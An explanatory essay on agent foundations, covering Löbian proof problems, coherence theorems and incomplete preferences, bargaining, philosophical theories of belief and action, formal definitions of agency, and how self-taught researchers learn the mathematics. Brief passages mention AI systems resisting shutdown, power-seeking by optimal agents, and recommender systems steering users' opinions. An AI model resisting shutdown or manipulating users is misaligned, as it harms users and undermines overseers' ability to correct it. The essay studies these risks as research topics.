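An agent that reasons by proof can go badly wrong even in a trivial choice. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, discusses an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes. The agent knows its own code and searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Assume for simplicity that it finds any such proof that exists.

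Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

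The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Every step is valid, but S is true only because the agent acted on the proof.

One repair is a rule called "playing chicken". The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. PA can prove that taking the $10 brings $10, so a proof of S would also yield a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves no falsehoods, it can't prove S. Soares describes one decision procedure that uses this rule as "somewhat unsatisfactory". The rule blocks the bad proof, but doesn't explain what "if I take the $10" should mean for an agent that won't take it.

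### Do coherence theorems show that capable agents maximise utility?

A strategy is *dominated* if some other available strategy is better for the agent in one respect and worse in none. Many writers on AI risk have claimed that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the simplest kind of case. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for taxi rides in a circle.

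In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the theorems that people cite for the general claim and found that none of them states it.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms that include completeness | The agent maximises expected utility |
| Dutch book theorems | The agent bets according to its probabilities | The probabilities must obey certain rules |
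| Cox's theorem | Axioms about degrees of belief | The beliefs behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | An undominated policy maximises expected utility |

The first group and Cox's theorem don't involve dominated strategies, and the Dutch book theorems restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness, which is part of what the popular claim is supposed to establish.

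Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. If an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a dollar to either one will make the agent choose it. But if an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg, then it is not indifferent. It has a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

One argument against gaps is that they can lose the agent money. The agent might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it has no preference against either swap, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that nothing forces it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule "never choose an option that is worse than one I previously turned down", which prevents this kind of loss without making it act against any of its preferences.

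Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some assumptions, so the popular claim was not a serious error. But Shah agreed that the theorems don't show that an AI system will have goals. Shah has also pointed out that a utility function over whole histories of the world can represent any behaviour. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching.

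In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell defended a version of the claim. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and assign these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them.

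Thornley replied that they had considered only one way of choosing, a short-sighted veto that ignores future trades. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that an agent can keep its preferences incomplete and still avoid dominated strategies, even under uncertainty, by planning ahead with a rule similar to Thornley's. In the cases he analysed where such an agent can't foresee its later choices, it can gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete only to a limited extent, however many choices it faces. Valdes had asked a more general question in *Let's look for coherence theorems*, which makes the popular claim precise and proves it false in general.

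Wentworth later conceded, in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, that no classic theorem leads from "powerful agent" to "expected utility maximiser", and said that such a theorem would first need a good definition of a powerful agent. He also knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, as any real agent would be. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that agents with inconsistent preferences are under some pressure to become more consistent, and Thornley's argument does not rule this out.

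Iliad's May 2026 course materials still said that any agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it had a utility function. Thornley objected in a comment that they repeated the mistake without mentioning his essay. Someone replied that his point was true and important, but that people find the conclusion convincing because many real tasks come with a complete ranking of outcomes, such as more profit being better than less. This argument is reasonable, but it is about what people will ask AI systems to do, and no theorem about dominated strategies supports it.

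Thornley wants to train AI systems to have preferential gaps about when they shut down, so that a small advantage from resisting would not lead them to resist. He thinks researchers had overlooked this approach because they mistakenly believed that capable agents must have complete preferences.

People who work on incomplete preferences need more theory. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a convex set of them, much as a credal set replaces a single probability distribution. It also becomes less obvious how to choose between gambles. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes offer the same chances of egg and album, so the left one seems better. But however the coin lands, the agent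 has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the agent should prefer the left box.

### Game theory beyond equilibrium

Coherence also applies to groups. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, consider an observer who bets with several players at once and may profit from the group even if no single player is sure to lose. The outcomes that give the observer no such opportunity are those that can occur in a *correlated equilibrium*. There, each player gets a recommendation from a shared source, such as a traffic light, and does best by following it if the others do.

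Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Suppose two players repeatedly play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, and value each round at γ times the one before. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating is worth 2/(1 − γ), while defecting at once is worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. By the *folk theorem*, if players are patient enough, almost any achievable result can be an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more than the others could limit them to.

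Arguments about blackmail depend on whether the victim expects to be blackmailed again. If an agent that follows causal decision theory expects more blackmailers, it has a reason to refuse the first one, because refusing may deter the rest. Schwarz therefore specifies that his victim will never be in such a situation again, since an example that leaves this open doesn't distinguish between the decision theories.

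Programs that read each other's code can reach a similar range of results in a single round. Each program plays its part in an intended outcome if its opponent's code passes some test, and punishes the opponent otherwise. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Neither repetition nor open code determines which of the many equilibria the players will reach, so they still have to bargain.

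John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose David and John get a cheese pizza, worth 0 to both, if they can't agree. The products are then 2 for mushroom, 6 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, and no lottery does better than pepperoni. Doubling all of John's utilities would double every product and leave the choice unchanged, as it should, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But the choice depends heavily on the fallback. If David could get something worth 2 on his own while John got nothing, pepperoni would bring David no gain, and Nash's solution would be a lottery with a 3/4 chance of anchovy and a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. Players therefore have a motive to improve their own fallback or threaten to worsen the other's, which raises the problem of blackmail again.

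For general background, Soares recommends a decision theory textbook by Martin Peterson and says he has heard good things about Steven Tadelis's game theory book, which he has not read. He suggests learning the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from Wikipedia. For an overview of the field's own problems, he recommends *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which he wrote with Fallenstein, and he lists a series of blog posts for readers who find it too fast.

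## What do the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of action contribute?

Decision theory assumes an agent with beliefs, preferences and a set of possible actions. It gives no way to tell which things in the world are agents, because any behaviour, even a robot's twitching, fits some utility function. Philosophers of mind and of action have long debated what it takes for a system to have beliefs and goals, what makes an internal state about one thing and not another, and what makes a movement an intentional action. Some current formal definitions of agency grew out of these debates.

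### When does a system have beliefs and goals?

*Functionalism* is the view that something is a mental state because of the job it does, whatever it is physically made of. Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975) describes an organism by a machine table, which gives the probabilities of the next state and of each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. Pain is then a feature of the table, so a creature with a very different body could also be in pain.

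The main rival to Putnam's theory was that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If so, mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain must all be able to enter that same state, which Putnam thought very unlikely. The rival theory would be false if even one psychological state, such as hunger, had different chemistry in octopuses and mammals. The two did evolve similar eyes separately, but the theory requires a match for every psychological state. We also recognise hunger by how an animal behaves, and behaviour is better evidence of how the animal is organised than of its chemistry.

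Functionalism gives researchers a reason to take seriously the idea that a program has beliefs and goals. But Putnam pointed out that everything fits some machine table under some description, so functionalists have to say which tables matter. He suggested that the table for pain should include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience. He also required that an organism that feels pain not divide into parts that each have such a table, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as one creature in pain. Researchers who study agents made up of smaller agents could not put the same condition on agency.

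Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from prediction instead. He describes three ways to predict what a system will do:

- From the *physical stance*, we work out what will happen from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics.
- From the *design stance*, we assume that the system works as designed. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
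- From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

Dennett argues that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable, across a wide range of behaviour, from the intentional stance. He maintains that belief is still more than a convenience for observers who know too little physics. He imagines Martians who can track every particle on Wall Street and predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they would miss a real pattern.

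Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses information theory to explain what it means for a pattern to be really there. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if we list every dot. If the picture shows five black bars and a few stray dots, we can send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions, which is shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows some description of the data that is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

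His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess computer in the grid out of about ten trillion cells. Applying the rule to every cell would predict its behaviour perfectly. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next move nearly as well by looking for a good one, which takes far less work but sometimes gives the wrong answer.

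Two patterns can also fit the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to Ella, and each predicts her behaviour well and dismisses the failures as noise. Dennett thinks they could predict her equally well in the long run while disagreeing about important cases, and that there might then be no fact about which of them is right. Anyone trying to infer a system's goals from its behaviour therefore has to allow for more than one correct answer.

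### Does the stance attribute goals too freely?

Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) summarises Daniel Dennett's view that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett considers whether the lectern he is speaking from counts. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He rejects this interpretation because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

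Dennett accepts the thermostat as the simplest possible case of a system with beliefs and desires. Jonathan Bennett objects in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Bennett would allow talk of beliefs and desires only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. For example, a cat may wait by a hole, climb a shelf and scratch at a door, and saying that it wants food connects all three. A thermostat does only one thing, which a short mechanical description already covers.

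In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a case that is harder to exclude. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is finite but unimaginably long. After each remark, a machine finds a listed conversation that starts with the exchange so far and types the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of all its replies.

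Block was arguing against behaviourism, which defines intelligence by what a system does or could do. His example is also a problem for Dennett, since we could predict the machine's replies from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person's. Dennett argues that only a richly organised system could behave as flexibly as a person. This is probably true of any machine that someone could build, but Block can refute a definition with a machine that is possible only in principle.

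### What makes a state about something?

In the two-coin example, the agent assigns a probability to "the coin is biased". When we do the mathematics, we take for granted that this number is about the coin. If the agent is a physical system, something has to make one of its internal states be about the coin. Dennett points out that a thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

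If a state is about whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a monkey gives its predator call when a branch falls. If the call is about whatever causes it, it means "predator or falling branch", and the monkey has made no mistake.

Teleosemantics uses biological function to explain how a representation can be false. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) describes Ruth Millikan's version, which distinguishes the monkey that produces an alarm call from the monkeys that respond to it. The call represents the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. Running for cover helps when there is a predator, so the call means "predator", and it is false when a monkey gives it in response to a branch.

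Bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, are a hard case for theories of representation. The magnets turn the bacteria toward magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere leads them down into deeper water, away from oxygen that would poison them. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan's essay "Biosemantics", compares two interpretations. Magnetic north causes the magnets to turn, so an account based on causes implies that the magnets represent north. Millikan's account is based on what the magnets do for the bacterium, so it implies that they represent the direction away from oxygen.

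The two accounts disagree about when the bacterium is in error. If someone holds a bar magnet above the water and the bacterium swims up and dies, its magnets have followed the magnetic field correctly but misrepresented where the oxygen is. Millikan's answer explains why the magnets evolved, but natural selection does not clearly determine whether they represent "away from oxygen", "toward safe water" or "down", because all three directions were the same where the bacteria evolved.

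Philosophers still disagree about how much these theories achieved. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers with links to Rutgers University considered it accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, but it holds that the theories had made important progress. A newcomer therefore can't just look up the right definition of "about" and put it into a theorem.

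### What makes a movement an action?

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, one that calls for the person's reason. Her main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people in the house. These are four descriptions of one action, and each after the first gives the reason for the one before it. The pump may squeak, but if he hasn't noticed, he isn't making it squeak intentionally. An action is therefore intentional only under some descriptions.

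Anscombe's account describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", but she did not think that the person acting had to go through a chain of reasoning in their head. Dennett quotes her remark about this order in support of his account of patterns.

In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without acting for that reason. Someone who visits a rich, sick aunt may want both to cheer her up and to inherit her money. Visiting serves both aims, but they may have gone only for the money. According to Davidson, the reason someone acts for consists of a desire and a belief that the action would help satisfy it, which together caused the action.

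Davidson then showed that a desire and belief can cause the very movement they give someone a reason to make without that movement being intentional. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused this, but he did not let go intentionally. Such a case is called a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson concluded that the causes have to work in the right way, and despaired of saying what the right way is.

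Both accounts deal mainly with action in the present. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is about intentions for the future, which Bratman argued are not just combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman has time to stop at only one of two equally good bookshops on her way home. Her beliefs and desires favour neither. Once she decides on the first, she plans her route around it, turns down invitations that would clash with it, and doesn't reconsider unless something changes. She has gained an intention, although she likes the two shops as much as before.

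The woman's intention to go to the first shop is more than her desire to go combined with her new belief that she will. Someone on a diet may want a dessert and expect to give in to temptation, without intending to eat it. They don't plan how to get the dessert, and may even avoid the restaurant. Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires don't. If the woman believes she has time for only one shop, she can still sensibly want to visit both, but she can't sensibly intend to.

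Computer scientists used Bratman's theory to design "belief–desire–intention" programs, which store the plans they have adopted so they don't have to deliberate again at every step. An agent with unlimited computing power would not need stored plans, because it could recalculate the best action each time. Intentions therefore belong in a theory of limited agents, and most of the decision theories above leave them out.

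### Defining an agent by the best description

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that gives its outputs for each input. They describe an *agent* by a goal, and assume that it usually takes the best action for that goal. If the two kinds of description start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

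P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals considered, and D is its average probability over all the devices.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. Each agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons. Each device's next move depended on its last move and the contents of the square ahead. The negative base-2 logarithm of A or D is the number of bits needed to describe the behaviour, so the method resembles Dennett's test for a real pattern.

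| Behaviour | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Probably a device (92%) |

Each step is one of four possible moves, so listing the steps takes 2 bits each. The random walk would take 200 bits to list, so neither description reveals a pattern in it. The definition also explains why some systems that only react still seem to have goals. A neural network that plays Go without looking ahead has a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is a short description of what it does. For a thermostat, a description of the mechanism is about as short as a description of the goal.

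Whether something counts as an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer considers. A guard who patrolled along the walls would count as a device, because "patrol the walls" is not on the observer's list of goals. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Describing its movement took 93 bits if it was treated as a device, 133 as an agent with a fixed goal, and only 44 as an agent that can switch goals.

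Unlimited computing power creates another problem. An observer who had it could describe any agent as a device that runs a planning program with a certain goal, so the device description would never be more than a fixed number of bits longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length when comparing descriptions. Dennett's Martians raise the same issue, since they lose nothing by doing without shortcuts.

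A group of papers on "as-if agency" drops the comparison. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks only whether a system's physical changes are consistent with those of a rational agent. We must be able to interpret its internal states as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and its outputs as the best actions for some goal given those beliefs. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent gets only clues about the current state.)

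The condition on beliefs is easy to meet. We can interpret the state of a counter that records *h* heads and *t* tails as a belief that the coin is biased, with odds of 1.6ʰ × 0.4ᵗ to 1, as in the two-coin example. We could also interpret it as a belief about whether the coin lands heads 60% of the time, with factors of 1.2 and 0.8 instead. Even a stone meets the condition, because we can interpret it as a reasoner who is already certain that the coin is fair, and no evidence changes a belief held with certainty.

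Researchers in this programme accept such results. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that a theory of agency should cover thermostats even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. This fits Dennett's point about Ella, but it does not help someone who needs to know which systems have goals that could be dangerous.

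### Defining an agent by what it would have done

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to them, but a rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe. The paper argues that definitions based on compression may count the rock as an agent, because they consider only what a system actually does, and the rock blocks the water as well as something trying to block it would. Such definitions also have trouble with a single yes-or-no choice, which is too short to compress.

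In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while going left gets it with probability 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. It will also go left if we make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side.

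Further experiments show the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so being on the right was only a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments correctly identify a system's decisions and the goals behind them.

The paper uses the definition to identify a gap in earlier safety work. Some recommendation systems might push people toward extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. A causal diagram seemed to show that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if developers train the model on past clicks, changes in how people react to content will change the model and therefore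 the recommendations. Under the new definition, the system may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

Under the definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would still turn on the attached device in a cold room if someone swapped the heater for a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Likewise, training by reinforcement learning counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually doesn't, because it no longer adapts. A fixed program that beats everyone at chess would therefore not be an agent on its own.

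Davidson's climber seems to be a counterexample in the other direction. Had he known that the rope was also tied to a rock, the thought of letting go would not have unnerved him, and he would have held on. His letting go depends on what it would bring about, but he did not decide to let go. One possible reply is that real decisions respond to their effects in more detail. If freeing himself had required untying a knot, a man who meant to do so would have untied it, whereas nerves would only have made him fumble. A definition that used this reply would have to specify how much detail is enough.

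### Finding conditions and breaking them

The arguments above share a method that works on other subjects too. Someone states conditions for a concept, someone else describes a case that satisfies the conditions but not the concept, or the reverse, and the conditions change. Block's argument shows several rounds of it:

1. Something is intelligent if it passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by typed conversation. But this makes one test infallible.
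2. It is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. But an intelligent machine might believe that acting intelligently is against its interests.
3. It is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly, whether or not it uses it. The machine that looks up its replies has this capacity, so this fails too.

Block showed that an earlier definition was wrong without needing a better one. He says that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without knowing what life is. Demski's game of Builder and Breaker works the same way, and philosophers have been playing it with "belief" and "action" for decades and have published their counterexamples.

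It is harder to tell whether a proposal solves a problem or changes the subject. Block considers the objection that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning by making it depend on what happens inside the machine. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop calling Jones a genius once we learned his method, so our ordinary idea of intelligence already takes into account how someone produces a performance.

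Putnam thought "change of meaning" was too vague to settle disputes about whether a new definition still describes the same thing. Temperature turned out to be the average energy of molecules, although the two concepts are different. It is usually more useful to check whether the new definition still serves the purpose people wanted it for. When Kenton and colleagues include a system's designers or training in the agent, their definition helps predict what retraining would produce, but it doesn't address whether the finished system will pursue goals by itself.

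### Should the philosophy come first?

Study guides mostly leave out academic philosophy. On one view, it is a prerequisite in its own right, because a proof can't show that a definition fails to capture the intended concept. Someone who doesn't know the examples of the climber or the lookup machine may spend months on a definition with a known counterexample. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes using Dennett's idea for some time before reading the original text, and then finding that Dennett had already considered complications that matter for formalising it and that the Wikipedia summary leaves out. *Agents and Devices* came out of a 2016 workshop on mathematical and philosophical conceptions of agency.

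On the other view, people can pick up the philosophy while they formalise. The Moonshot Alignment Program tells learners to formalise a concept, test its mathematical properties and keep criticising their assumptions. *Discovering Agents* gives this view some support. It distinguishes acting for a reason from merely doing what there is a reason to do, even though its survey of earlier definitions includes Dennett but none of the philosophers of action. Kenton and colleagues found the gap in the recommender proposal by working out a causal model in detail, and reading about beliefs would not have revealed it. Nobody could finish the philosophy first anyway, since philosophers have not agreed on answers.

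These individual cases don't show how either kind of researcher does on average. They do suggest that the choice is less stark than it sounds, because each of these formal papers starts from one or two philosophical ideas rather than a whole field. Someone about to define "goal" or "belief" can read *Real Patterns*, which is 25 pages long, along with Block's paper and a few replies, in less time than it takes to work through a chapter of Durrett. They will then have several cases on which to test a definition before proving anything about it.

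## How do self-taught researchers learn this material?

Learning the mathematics takes months or years, compared with a few days to read the philosophy papers. Several people in the field learned much of the mathematics outside a degree course, and a few of them recorded what they studied, how long it took and what resulted.

### Four histories

Nate Soares studied in his spare time from 11 August to 12 December 2013, while working as a programmer at Google. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he estimates that he spent just under 500 hours on seven textbooks, and says he finished five. Most weeks he studied for 30 to 40 hours, before work, at lunch, in the evenings and for much of the weekend. He then went to a MIRI workshop, where he contributed enough to become a research associate. During those months he also helped Benja Fallenstein find a result about agents that trust their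 successors. MIRI hired him full-time about a month later, and he became its executive director fourteen months after that.

This is a remarkable result for 500 hours, but Soares already had a degree in computer science, had taken a course in real analysis, and had won regional mathematics competitions at school. Two of the seven books, on cognitive science and on biases in human judgement, turned out to have little to do with MIRI's research. The pace also affected his work and health. He says his work at Google fell from "exemplary" to "good", he lost a little weight, and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep.

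Alex Turner began working through MIRI's guide in 2018, as a graduate student, and reviewed about one textbook a month. The reviews collected in *Becoming Stronger* cover set theory, linear algebra, statistics, reinforcement learning and both volumes of Terence Tao's *Analysis*. Turner learned to write proofs and read equations fluently, but estimates that he forgot 95% of the content. In early 2020 an interviewer asked him to integrate *x* log *x*, a school calculus problem, and he couldn't do it, although he had revised calculus the previous spring. He later finished his doctorate and published theorems about when optimal agents seek power.

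Turner later wrote that he had studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt obliged to know as much as the researchers he admired. One of those researchers replied that he had learned a lot of science mainly because he found it exciting, and that applied mathematics and computer science would probably have been a better use of the time.

John Wentworth needed several attempts at linear algebra. His *Study Guide* lists three textbooks and two courses at different schools, followed by two more courses on linear systems. Of these, he strongly recommends only Stephen Boyd's lectures on linear dynamical systems, which he thinks work best after a course or two in linear algebra. The effort was worthwhile for him, since he used linear algebra on a problem about abstraction the day before writing that part of the guide.

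Alex Altair's history is the least successful. By early 2025, Altair was working through the graduate mathematics curriculum alone, and this seemed to be going well. Altair could also take part in technical conversations and kept being invited to workshops. But after three years of research, Altair had not produced a result, despite having expected to have something fit for a paper by then. Progress in learning the mathematics is weak evidence of progress in getting results with it.

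Most of the people who wrote these accounts stayed in AI safety. Someone who spent 500 hours on logic and then went back to their old job had little reason to publish their timetable. The accounts therefore show that this kind of study can work, but not how often it does. A commenter on *Learning math in time for alignment*, who studied mathematics alone from 2017 to 2019 to work on agent foundations, linked to some notes on how to learn. Another reader objected that the notes read like a series of assertions and asked how much of them the writer actually knew, a question that applies to most advice of this kind.

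### Making a textbook stick

Soares's method was to read, do the exercises, and write out the hard parts in his own words. This was easy until he reached a book on model theory without having practised any formal logic. In *On learning difficult things*, he describes reading each chapter about three times. On the first reading he could check each step of a proof but had no idea what was going on. On the second he understood what the theorems meant, and on the third he saw why anyone would want to prove them. He studied for only 30–50% of the time he set aside, compared with about 80% for easier books. When he couldn't do the exercises even after rereading, he wrote an explanation of the chapter in a text file, which often made the exercises easy.

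Turner used Anki to avoid forgetting what he had learned. Anki is a flashcard program that waits longer before showing a card again each time the user remembers it. After 71 days he had about 900 cards and was reviewing them for half an hour a day. A year later he reported using it on 362 of the past 365 days. His cards include definitions and short problems that he can do in his head. Other people have had less success with it. One reader, who studied alone for about a year and reviewed 100–200 cards consistently, often forgot the facts on them but remembered things he had understood deeply.

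Controlled experiments support the two principles behind Anki, which are to test yourself and to spread the tests out. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either read it again or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled more, by 81% to 75%. A week later, the students who had tested themselves recalled more, by 56% to 42%. A 2021 meta-analysis by Chunliang Yang and colleagues combined 222 classroom studies of quizzes and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. (With an effect of that size, the average student in the quizzed group would do better than about 69% of the other group.)

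Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor tested the effect of spacing on learning to count the distinct orderings of a string of letters. College students did ten practice problems, either all at once or in two sessions a week apart. The two groups did about equally well on a test one week later, but after four weeks the students who had spaced their practice scored 64% and the others scored 32%. In a second experiment, students who did nine problems in one sitting remembered no more than students who did three. A reader who does every exercise at the end of a chapter on the same day may therefore be wasting much of the effort.

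Rohrer and colleagues later ran a larger trial in 54 seventh-grade classes. For four months, some classes got worksheets that mixed different kinds of problem, while others got the same problems grouped by kind. On a surprise test a month later, the mixed group scored 61% and the other group 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. Mixed practice makes students decide which method a problem needs, which a textbook's chapter heading usually reveals. The result gives some support to Turner's advice to read several textbooks at once, although the trial mixed problems on a worksheet, not textbooks.

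Beginners also benefit from studying complete solutions before they try problems alone. A 2023 meta-analysis of 55 studies in mathematics, by Christina Barbieri and colleagues, found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations for these *worked examples*. The advantage shrinks as people gain experience and can reverse, so a learner should gradually switch to solving problems unaided. Many graduate textbooks print exercises without solutions, which makes it difficult to start with worked examples. The Iliad Intensive's course materials include solutions, and their exercises on AIXI are self-contained.

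All of these experiments measured whether people could recall facts or solve familiar kinds of problems a few weeks later. Turner had that kind of difficulty with the integral, but Altair's difficulty was different. None of the experiments tested whether flashcards or worked examples help anyone find a new theorem.

### Partners, courses and a chateau

Soares's main advice to people studying alone is to find a friend to do it with. He usually got stuck on something silly, such as misreading an "or", and lost hours to a mistake that a companion could have caught in ten seconds. The companion needn't know more than he did, as long as they made different mistakes. He had not managed to find one when he wrote this. Altair's fellows at Dovetail arranged their own meetings to read papers and textbooks together, including Wentworth's work on natural latents.

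Altair also encourages fellows to write explanations of other people's research, because this shows them what they don't yet understand. Fellows wrote four of these explainers in the first three months. Explainers take a long time to write, and Altair concedes that this may leave less time for new results. In a 2018 experiment by Aloysius Koh and colleagues, students who taught a lesson from memory did better on a test a week later than students who taught it from a script, and about as well as students who had only practised recalling it. Fellows would therefore probably learn more by writing the first draft without looking at the paper.

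Wentworth built a similar exercise into a six-week online training programme in 2022. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes a week in which each participant picked a mathematical idea just beyond their grasp, learned it, and wrote it up. A partner then read the draft and described the mental picture it gave them, so the writer could compare it with the intended one. The participant who wrote the account loved the exercise but spent the week learning and never finished the write-up. In another session, participants had to state a conjecture and prove it. Wentworth said afterwards that many had turned an intuitive idea into a definition without claiming that anything followed from it.

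Formal courses in this field are scarce. *My experience building mathematical ML skills with a course* notes that most resources for beginners in alignment suit people who want to run experiments. In 2025, ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, and the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training centre in Vermont, offered a course for people with the skills of a university mathematics student, whether or not they had a degree. It was to run for six weeks, with an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and about two hours of problems each week. The topics included Markov decision processes, bandits and the number of examples a learner needs. The organisers asked applicants to solve two problems, one fairly easy and one hard. They charged $200 but promised to refund $25 for each week attended and the last $50 on completion.

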